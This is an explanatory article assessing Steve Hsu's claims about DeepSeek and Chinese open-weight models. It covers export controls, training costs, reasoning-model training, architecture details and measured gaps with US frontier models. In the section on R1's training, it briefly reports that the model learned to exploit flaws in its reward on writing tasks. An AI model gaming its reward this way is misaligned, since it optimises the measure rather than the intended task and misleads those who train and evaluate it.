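# Steve Hsu on DeepSeek and Chinese open-weight language models

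## Who is Steve Hsu, and what had he predicted about Chinese AI before DeepSeek?

Steve Hsu is a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University, where he also spent eight years as vice president for research. He studies black holes, in particular how their radiation could carry information about what fell in. He has founded several companies, including SafeWeb, an encryption start-up that took money from the CIA's venture fund and worked on ways around China's internet firewall; Genomic Prediction, which screens embryos for disease risk; and SuperFocus, which builds AI systems for businesses. He also hosts Manifold, an interview podcast about science, technology and geopolitics. He had been discussing China's chip industry on the podcast for almost three years by the time the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek became famous in January 2025.

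### DeepSeek and the chip rules

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models, owns DeepSeek. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model with an unusually low reported training cost. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Both are open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. DeepSeek published them, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the models. A developer can publish weights and still keep its training data and code private. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their leading models private and sold access to the models.

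DeepSeek did its work under American export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced rules that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The rules also restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, to keep China from making the chips itself. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the chip restrictions as a landmark in relations between the two countries.

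The limits on chips depended on performance thresholds, including one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. To get under that threshold, Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 chips, which slowed the links between them without reducing their processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, was a similar adaptation of the newer H100. Gregory Allen testified to the science committee of the House of Representatives that officials had understood by December 2022 that these sales undercut the policy. The government did not block either chip until October 2023.

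### From two minds to a forecast

Hsu's first Manifold episode on chips came out in February 2022, eight months before the rules. His guest was Jon Y, the Taipei-based creator of the Asianometry videos on Asian technology and history. Hsu made no prediction about AI. He said he was "of two minds" about whether China would catch up in semiconductors. He thought China had plenty of skilled people and money, and a talent for organisation. But he also thought chipmaking was one of the most competitive industries in the world, and extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the technique that draws the finest circuits, had taken about twenty years to get working.

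Jon Y was more doubtful than Hsu. He regarded a chip that nobody can sell at a profit as a science-fair project, and he expected progress to be difficult. Hsu replied that Washington had already wrecked the Chinese company Huawei's phone business by cutting it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made its phone processors. He suggested that a country vulnerable to such a cutoff needs to be able to make its own chips, even at a loss. Jon Y agreed, but said two or three years would be too short to tell whether China's policy had worked.

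Huawei's launch of the Mate 60 Pro prompted the next episode, in September 2023. CSIS noted that Huawei's HiSilicon subsidiary designed the phone's main processor and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made it. The chip was of the seven-nanometre class, which surprised both Hsu and his guest, TP Huang, a computer scientist who follows Chinese technology. SMIC had no EUV machines, because the United States kept the Dutch firm ASML from selling them to China. It had to use older machines and multi-patterning, in which several passes over the same layer produce finer lines than one pass could. That made people wonder about the yield, the share of chips that work. Huang guessed that it was between 70 and 80 per cent. Hsu thought the exact figure mattered less than analysts supposed. A fall from 70 to 50 per cent makes each working chip about 40 per cent more expensive, and a company with no other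 supplier will pay that.

Hsu drew on his own years as a founder to explain SMIC's progress. He argued that a start-up can usually match a big company's engineering on a mature product, but nobody wants to buy from it because it may run out of money or fail to scale up when the orders come. Chinese makers of chip tools had faced this problem while SMIC could buy American machines. Once Washington cut off that supply, SMIC had to buy from the Chinese firms and help them improve. Hsu said the sanctions had "solved a kind of alignment problem or coordination problem" for China, and called this a huge gift to the start-ups. He excluded the hardest items, above all EUV, and admitted that he wasn't sure the description fitted the whole production chain.

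Huang gave the example of SMIC, which had decided to equip a new Beijing plant without American tools. The people responsible for yield hated the idea, because they could get 90 per cent on a 28-nanometre process with machines from the American firm Applied Materials but only 75 per cent with Chinese ones, and they expected to be penalised for the difference. Management insisted because it feared sanctions that had not yet come. If Huang's source was right, the threat of sanctions was enough to start the process Hsu described.

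Many people in the industry also thought the controls were failing. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) had said so in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* nine days before the episode. But Fuller (2023) argued in *Tech War or Phony War* that American licensing of chipmaking equipment had been surprisingly loose since October 2022, and that China had made little progress in replacing the critical American, Dutch and Japanese tools. If that is correct, the Mate 60 Pro is evidence of leaky rules and gives little support to the theory that sanctions had helped Chinese toolmakers.

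Late in the conversation, Hsu made the first real forecast of the series. He said that if the United States cut China off from Nvidia chips completely, some Chinese companies would suffer, perhaps for one or two years, but the overall pace of Chinese AI development would not slow by much. This was conditional on SMIC being able to make seven-nanometre AI chips at scale. The forecast was therefore wrong if SMIC reached that scale and a chip shortage still held Chinese AI back after about 2025. If SMIC never reached it, the forecast was not tested, though the optimism behind it would look misplaced. Within a month, Washington partly imposed this cut-off by blocking the A800 and H800.

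This reasoning depended heavily on two premises. One was that Chinese developers could leave CUDA, the software framework that ties AI programmers to Nvidia's hardware. Huang put the number of CUDA developers at four or five million and said he had read of some two million for Ascend, Huawei's competing line of AI chips. He also repeated Huawei's claim that half of China's large language models had been trained on Ascend. The other premise was that China would need relatively few GPUs, the chips that do the heavy calculation in AI. Huang said it would need several hundred million phone processors but "maybe a few hundred thousand GPUs", so AI would hardly strain SMIC's factories. Hsu agreed and added that the chips people used to train language models were themselves seven-nanometre parts. That was true of the A100, but Nvidia was by then selling the H100, which was made on a finer process.

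Hsu's second prediction in the episode was that Chinese companies would keep buying from Chinese suppliers even if Washington lifted the sanctions, because they would fear that the sanctions might return. This prediction can be proven wrong only if the United States relaxes the rules and Chinese companies start buying substantially from foreign suppliers again.

In *China Today*, an August 2024 episode, Hsu discussed the chip war again with Victor, a founder who had run a technology company in Beijing for seven years. A clip about the failure of the chip sanctions circulated on X. A few weeks later, as a guest on the British podcast Seeking Truth from Facts, Hsu made the much broader claim that China had "more or less closed almost all technological gaps" with the rest of the world. It is hard to know what evidence would count against this. A year earlier he had said the EUV gap would take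 a long time to close, and he presumably said "almost" to allow for that.

### The letter from Shanghai

In November 2024 Hsu recorded an episode alone in a Shanghai hotel room at the end of a three-week trip. It seems to have been his first visit to China since 2019, so he had made his earlier forecasts from outside the country. During the trip he gave physics seminars in Shanghai and Beijing and met venture capitalists and technologists. He said more than once that he couldn't share everything he had learned because some of it was confidential. He spends less than four minutes of the episode on AI and chips. The rest covers other subjects, including a stone monument in Kunming on which he found his father's name.

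Hsu said everyone he met had a "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. They believed that China would manage to do the AI training it needed and would not fall "way behind" in the race for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people in every area) or for the superintelligence that might follow. They conceded that China might not fully catch up and might wait years for its own EUV machine, but this didn't worry them. Many also told him that the chip war had only helped Chinese companies.

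In the same passage Hsu stated, in his own voice and without saying how he knew, that China had national plans to build data centres, supply them with electricity and Chinese-made chips, and keep up with developments in AI. This is the easiest claim in the passage to check, because observers can see whether the data centres and chip factories get built. His phrase "way behind" is harder to check because he never said how many months he meant.

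Hsu's view of American policy was also his own, though his contacts plainly shared it. He called the chip war of President Biden and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, "stupid" for two reasons. The first was the coordination argument from 2023, and the second was timing. As Hsu understood the policy, its designers had thought AGI was so close that holding China back briefly would let America get there alone. Such a ban hurts the other side at first but helps it once it has substitutes, so the ban makes sense only if AGI comes before then. Hsu thought the designers had got the date wrong, and said that things did not look as if they were "playing out that way". Someone who expected AGI within two or three years could accept everything he said about Chinese supply chains and still favour the ban.

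Another part of the episode started an argument. Physicists in China had complained to Hsu that their universities award promotions and bonuses by counting papers and citations, and that senior professors push their own former students ahead of everyone else. Hsu called this "more of like a mafia system". He thought it hindered deep conceptual work but not applied science or the building of large experiments, and he said Western academia was going the same way.

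### The argument with Gwern

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has written for years about the effects of training larger AI models on more data, drew a very different moral from this account. Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted almost all of his thread on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 November. Gwern found Hsu's admissions interesting because Hsu had long talked up Chinese science. Gwern argued that if even Hsu described a mafia-like scientific culture and a confidence that China did not need to hurry, then China was content to follow fast behind whoever went first, and Americans who called for a race would be creating one.

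Commenters went back to the transcript, and one called Gwern's account a somewhat lossy reflection of what Hsu had said, quoting the passage about national plans for chips and data centres. Hsu then replied on X that the mafia habits existed in the West too, and that Italian academics had first used the word in this sense. He wrote that China was not against big breakthroughs, least of all obvious ones, and was pursuing AI, semiconductors and new energy technology in a coordinated way. He accepted the label of China hawk to the extent that he had been calling US–China competition unavoidable for over a decade. Chinese government and industry, he wrote, were planning together to stay at the frontier in AI, including AGI and superintelligence. But China's leaders were less susceptible to "visionaries", by which he meant grifters, so fewer people there expected either doom or a technological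 singularity.

The transcript supports Hsu on the mafia point, since he had said on the podcast that the West was catching the same disease. Gwern had more evidence on the larger point than his critics allowed. On the podcast, Hsu predicted that China would stay "abreast" and perhaps never fully catch up. He made the stronger claim, that China would stay at the frontier, only in the reply. How much the weakness Hsu described matters also depends on what kind of work frontier AI is. It matters a great deal if the next advance needs a new idea that no committee would reward, but hardly at all if the work resembles building a giant neutrino detector, which has a known goal and takes money and good engineers.

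Gwern set out his own view at more length in *The State of Chinese AI*, an essay from about the same time. His "extreme bear case", as he called it, begins with a different account of what the export controls do. He supposed that China already had hundreds of thousands of H100s, smuggled or bought through third parties, but that they were scattered, a dozen here and a thousand there. To train a frontier model, one owner has to put a huge number of chips in one place, get them working together and run them for three months or more. Elon Musk could build a data centre with over 100,000 GPUs in a year or so. (Fourteen months earlier, Huang had thought a few hundred thousand would be enough for all of China.) With its computing power so spread out, China would produce small, cheap, open models at almost no profit, and its researchers would spend their time copying the latest Western product.

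Gwern thought a lack of will held Chinese AI back more than the controls did. He asked who in China would start a company when investors could go after the founder's apartment if it failed, and who would want to be the next Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who got into trouble with the authorities, or to say that Xi Jinping had got AI wrong. He expected Chinese AI to stay "just 6 months behind" permanently, even without sanctions, and each step to get harder as the training runs grew.

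Unlike Hsu, Gwern gave readers dates by which to judge him. Counting from November 2024, he asked whether in six months the research result everyone was rushing to imitate would be Chinese, whether in twelve months the world's best AI data centre would be in mainland China, and whether in eighteen months people would turn to a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better than any Western one. If the bear case was right, all three answers would be no. He also wrote that he didn't necessarily believe all of it too strongly, since China was far away and he knew no Mandarin.

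Hsu and Gwern disagreed less about the present than their tone suggests. If China always stayed six months behind, both could claim to have been right, because it would not have fallen "way behind". Neither thought lifting the export controls would change much. They differed over whether the gap would widen as training became more expensive, and whether anyone in China was willing to pay for the next step. About two months before R1 came out, Gwern described DeepSeek as a maker of open models that were very cheap at the things they did well, with nothing about them "to really stir the animal spirits".

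## Were DeepSeek's models really thirty times cheaper, as Hsu said?

Ten days after R1's release, Hsu discussed DeepSeek with TP Huang in *US-PRC Tech War*, episode 78 of Manifold. He said DeepSeek had trained its models with "maybe one thirtieth" of the compute (the amount of calculation) that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic needed, and that the models cost about one thirtieth as much to run as OpenAI's best. Later he said that the core pre-training of one of them, evidently V3, cost under $6 million. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

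The evidence supports the $6 million figure. Hsu's ratio for training looks nearly three times too high on the best public comparison. His ratio for running the models is about right for prices, but he presented it as a ratio of costs.

### The training bill

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used H800 chips for 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, 119,000 of further training on longer texts, and 5,000 of post-training, which shapes how a model answers. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, so the total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million. Pre-training alone comes to $5.328 million, so Hsu's "five and a half million" was, if anything, slightly high.

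Hsu complained that many Americans online still didn't believe the figure, but the arithmetic is plausible. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with 2,048 chips, which at the stated hours takes about 54 days. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Each chip must have performed about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a big training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the figure at face value in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens.

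DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covers one successful training run. The company said it had left out earlier research and experiments with designs and data. The figure also excludes salaries, such as those of the team that, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, spent several months developing V3's compressed attention memory. Data Center Dynamics, in *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, objected that DeepSeek had not rented its servers. Amodei repeated a report, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and he valued them at about $1 billion. At that average price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. DeepSeek also used the outputs of an early R1-series model to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and the figure excludes the cost of training that model.

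Hsu compared the compute used to train one model with the compute used to train another, so the hours of a single training run are the right measure for both. These omissions from the $5.576 million would matter if he had compared that figure with an American company's whole budget.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not published the GPU hours used to train their leading models, but Meta had done so for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s, which calculate as fast as the H800s used for V3. That is eleven times V3's total and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour.

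Almost all of this difference arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about an eleventh as many. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, and by the same rule of thumb they got nearly the same amount of computation per second out of each chip. For Hsu's ratio to be true, an American lab would have needed almost three times Llama's compute. If the closed labs were already training models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the gap between them and DeepSeek was probably less than elevenfold.

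Amodei gave the nearest thing to a figure from a closed lab when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted this on 29 January and said he had not seen it anywhere before. Thirty times V3's training cost is $167 million, well above a few tens of millions.

Amodei also argued that V3's training cost was no lower than the existing trend predicted, calling DeepSeek "on-trend at best". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, and guessed that this accounted for another factor of two in cost. On these assumptions, V3 would be on trend if it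 cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times V3's training cost is $45 million, so his conclusion follows if Sonnet cost less than that.

The weak point in Amodei's argument is the fourfold rate. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. He thought progress had sped up since, and he added gains from hardware and engineering, but the total was a guess. At the older rate, V3 would probably be ahead of the trend. Amodei also ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls. But Meta's hours fit his account of the size of the gap much better than Hsu's. Amodei conceded that DeepSeek's engineering contained "genuine and impressive innovations" and thought V3 deserved the attention that R1 got.

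Turning V3 into R1 added little to the cost. In a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported that the extra training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and the rest went on making training examples. DeepSeek again left out its preparatory experiments, which it ran on A100s with a smaller model.

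### The price of an answer

In January 2025 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, its best widely available reasoning model. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. o1 cost about 27 times as much for both, so Hsu's thirty is a fair rounding. The models were also comparable on the tasks that reasoning training improves most. In DeepSeek's tests R1 correctly answered 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and o1's official score was 79.2 per cent.

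But Hsu called this the cost to run the models. A price also includes the seller's profit and some of its research spending, and it depends on how much competition the seller faces. R1 and V3, for example, have the same design and number of parameters, so they cost roughly the same to run per token, yet DeepSeek's standard price for V3's output was $1.10, half its price for R1's. OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-4o's output, a sixth of its price for o1's and about nine times DeepSeek's price for V3's. o1 may have been much more expensive to run than GPT-4o, or OpenAI may have been charging a premium for reasoning while it had almost no competition. OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle this.

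The price of an answer also depends on its length, and a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on one answer. DeepSeek admitted that R1 sometimes generated more reasoning than simple questions needed. The price ratio per answer could therefore be higher or lower than the ratio per token.

The open weights allow a better test, because other companies can run R1 on their own machines and must cover their own costs. Hsu said American firms were already offering it "at very low prices", but he gave no figures. He thought distilled models, small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, could raise the saving to a hundredfold if they were good enough for narrow business tasks, but he said nobody yet knew whether they were. He still thought the savings should already have changed American plans for data centres.

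### How DeepSeek did it

V3 is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, DeepSeek split the main block of calculation into many small blocks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Every token also goes through a shared expert. V3 can therefore store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion of them for each token. In this design, a few experts often get most of the tokens while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Engineers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score, and after each training step it slightly lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

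A second saving comes when people use the model. To produce a new token, a language model uses stored data about every earlier token, and in a long conversation this data takes up a lot of the chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version of the data for each token and reconstructs what it needs from that. DeepSeek had already used this method in V2, the previous model.

DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use half the memory of 16-bit ones and are faster to multiply but less precise. It described V3 as the first demonstration of this on an extremely large model. It also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data, which was especially useful on H800s, whose links are slow.

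Hsu made fun of the popular explanation for all this, that DeepSeek had to be clever because it had few chips, as the "mid to high wit narrative". He thought it overlooked how hard the work was, and said that many teams in the same position would have failed. He called the work "extremely G loaded", meaning that it depended heavily on general intelligence, which psychologists call g. If a shortage of chips were enough, many other teams should have matched DeepSeek. Huang supported Hsu by pointing out that hardly anyone outside the United States and China was training competitive models, apart from the French company Mistral for a while.

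That is a good argument against scarcity as the whole explanation. Amodei agreed with part of it, writing that export controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations and that its engineers were very talented. But a shortage can still explain why talented people chose to work on efficiency. Hsu (2026) made this connection himself in *State of AI, Summer 2026*, saying that Chinese labs were working with less compute and less money, "so their models tend to be more efficient". It is harder to establish how rare the ability was. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds savings of this kind, and most don't publish them.

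### Reasoning without human examples

Hsu was most excited about how DeepSeek had taught R1 to reason. He said the big American labs were paying graduate students in physics or chemistry to solve problems and write down their thinking, then training models on the results. He said he knew this from companies that supplied the data, and that such suppliers were making billions of dollars a year. DeepSeek, he said, had found "a totally different way", based on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The labs "possibly" no longer needed the human examples. Hsu called this earth-shattering and thought Scale AI, one of the best-known suppliers, had reason to be bitter.

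The clearest case is R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with V3's base model, as it stood after pre-training, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code against tests, and rewarded correct answers. It gave a second reward, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning between the required markers, but neither reward depended on how the model had reasoned.

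DeepSeek then graded each answer against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for one answer, and $A_i$ sets how much training raises or lowers the probability of such an answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The method doesn't need the second large model that the standard technique uses to estimate an answer's reward while it is being written.

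After 10,400 steps of this training, R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers had grown much longer, and it had begun to check its work and go back over its mistakes. Its answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument.

To fix this, DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand starter examples. It selected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning. Next came fine-tuning on about 800,000 more examples, most of them correct solutions that the model had generated, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

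The effect of the starter examples supports Hsu. After fine-tuning on them, but before reinforcement learning, the early R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0 per cent in mathematics. DeepSeek blamed the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0 per cent, and the finished R1 reached 79.8 per cent, barely above R1-Zero's score. So for mathematics with a checkable answer, the human editing mainly made the reasoning more pleasant to read.

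Even so, R1-Zero depended on human work in other ways. People had written many of the exam questions and their answer keys. V3's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledged that this helped the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from the training questions because they were hard to check. For tasks such as writing, where no program can reliably check the answer, DeepSeek still used people to create examples, and it kept the reinforcement learning short because the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

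The American labs were also more familiar with the method than Hsu suggested. During the episode, Huang wondered whether OpenAI had quietly done something similar for o1. Hsu answered that he knew the labs were buying human reasoning. That may well be true, but they could have been using reinforcement learning too. According to Amodei, Anthropic and OpenAI were both training models this way in 2024, and R1 "essentially replicates" o1.

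In July 2026 Hsu described a big cottage industry in which professors, postdocs and other scientists were paid to prepare data for post-training, a business he had thought DeepSeek might make unnecessary. The data included examples of people solving problems and explaining their thinking, the same kind he had talked about in January 2025. He credited post-training with most of AI's recent progress in mathematics and physics, though he said he didn't know this for sure. Some of the data was synthetic, he said, but most of it was probably still "heavily dependent on humans to generate". He called the process "brute force-ish" and said that ideally models would improve by reasoning and checking their own work. He opened the same episode with a recruitment message for friends at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI labs and was offering $300,000 a year to people who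 could invent puzzles that models couldn't yet solve.

Because Hsu said "possibly," the earlier claim is not flatly wrong. But demand for human experts continued, and DeepSeek's own paper helps explain why. Reinforcement learning can replace worked solutions when a program can check the result, but much of research has no answer key, and someone still has to write the hard problems. DeepSeek did not return to the pure method for V4, its 2026 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company first trained a separate specialist model for each field on curated examples, then applied reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to match the specialists.

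### A look inside V4

Hsu also used V4 in that July episode to show what outsiders can learn from an open lab. He said he had no idea what architecture OpenAI's or Anthropic's models used, whereas DeepSeek publishes its weights and well-written papers on its design decisions. His example was manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a change to how information passes between a network's layers.

In an ordinary network of this type, each layer adds its result to a running signal:

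$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

The old signal $x_l$ passes through unchanged, so a late layer can still use an early layer's output. Hyper-connections, which Hsu credited to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, replace the single signal with several parallel ones, typically four, and mix them at every layer with a matrix of learned numbers. Hsu described them as side channels that let information skip layers, but the ordinary design already allows that.

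The mixing causes trouble because its effects multiply from layer to layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports DeepSeek's test of the original version on a model with 27 billion parameters. The combined matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000, and training became unstable after about 12,000 steps. Hsu described this problem correctly, and he was also right that DeepSeek solved it by restricting the matrices.

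DeepSeek's restriction is that the numbers in each row and column of the matrix add up to one, and none of them may be negative. Hsu misstated it, saying that "the norm squared" of every row and column had to equal one, which means that the squares of the numbers add up to one. DeepSeek's rule makes every new signal a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't be larger than the largest of them, and the total across the channels stays the same. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so both properties hold for any number of layers.

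Hsu's condition would not have worked. In a four-by-four matrix whose entries are all ½, the squares in each row and column add up to one, as he required. But if all four channels carry the value 1, the matrix turns each into 2, and ten such layers multiply the signal by 1,024.

DeepSeek enforces the real rule by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the columns and the rows in turn, 20 times. Xie and colleagues reported that with four channels the whole scheme adds 6.7 per cent to training time. *oHC* (2026) points out that the result after 20 rounds is only approximately correct, and proposes using orthogonal matrices instead, which rotate the signals without stretching them. The squared entries in each row and column of an orthogonal matrix do add up to one, but the rows must also be at right angles to each other, a condition missing from Hsu's description.

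## Did the models show that China had caught up and that chip export controls had failed?

In the January 2025 episode, Hsu said that most Americans, including supposed experts, had thought China was a year or two behind in language models, but many were now realising "that actually there's kind of no gap". He also thought American chip sanctions were unlikely to create one. He later qualified both conclusions.

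### How far behind were they?

Hsu relied on benchmark scores and on his own trials of V3 and R1. He found them as good as o1 at answering questions and solving hard problems, though he hadn't used them for coding. The published scores do show R1 roughly level with o1. But OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. Hsu's description of o1 as perhaps the best model "currently available at scale" was fair, because the public couldn't use o3 yet, but he was still comparing DeepSeek's newest model with one that OpenAI was about to replace.

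Gregory Allen gave a less flattering estimate in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025. He judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which implies a lag of six months or a little more. Hsu came close to agreeing in April on Seeking Truth from Facts. He said that any gap "could be something like six months or less", and that several of the companies Beijing had named as its AI champions were also more or less level with the West.

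In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran the first American government test, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". But one of the American models was GPT-5, which had been out for less than two months, so a six-month lag could have produced the same result. The test is evidence against the claim that there was no gap, but it does little to test Hsu's April estimate.

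CAISI did put a number on the lag after testing V4 Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which was by then eight months old.

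CAISI's scale gives V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the odds that GPT-5.5 solves it are about 12 to 1. The difference varied greatly with the kind of task:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
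| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software faults | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

The mathematics results alone would still support the description "kind of no gap". On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it kept PortBench private, so no developer could have trained on the answers. Its finding therefore deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and has an interest in the result.

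Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a smaller lag. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The tests covered cybersecurity, the field in which V4 Pro looked worst in CAISI's table.

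GLM-5.2 was also the model Hsu (2026) chose for his comparison in July. He considered it pretty close to the best American models, but "not quite as good at software development and agentic tasks". (In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps using tools.) His judgement was sound, since Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* compares the model with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released not quite seven months earlier.

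Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer still that summer. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* noted that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's own list. But when the British and American institutes jointly tested K3 on cyberattacks, it could not complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

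The most pessimistic estimate came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, July 2026) described minutes of an investor meeting in which DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors, which suggests that those reports were not entirely invented.

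These estimates measure different things. CAISI and AISI counted back to the release of a comparable public model, while Liang may have been comparing DeepSeek with models American labs had not yet released, or estimating how long DeepSeek would take to build an equivalent. On the published tests, Hsu's "six months or less" was a little low for 2025 and more accurate by the summer of 2026. He was closer than the experts he mocked, if they really believed the gap was two years.

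### Did the Chinese labs copy American models?

A short lag can mean that a laboratory is almost as good as its rivals, or that it is quick to copy them. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had improperly distilled OpenAI's models by training on their outputs. CSIS thought the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. But these replies don't prove distillation, because the web was by then full of text written by ChatGPT, and a model could have picked up the name there. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in the later version of its R1 paper, saying that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models but that it had not added them on purpose.

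In February 2026 Anthropic made a broader accusation of "industrial-scale distillation" by Chinese labs. Latent Space (2026) noted that Z.ai was not among the labs named. Later in the year Anthropic made a similar claim about Alibaba. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *DeepSeek pause fundraise after comments on compute gap to US leaked* quoted its claim that nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. Even at 5,000 tokens each, these exchanges would equal only about 1 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. But they would outnumber the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 by 36 to one. If the claim is right, the copying could have helped a great deal with post-training.

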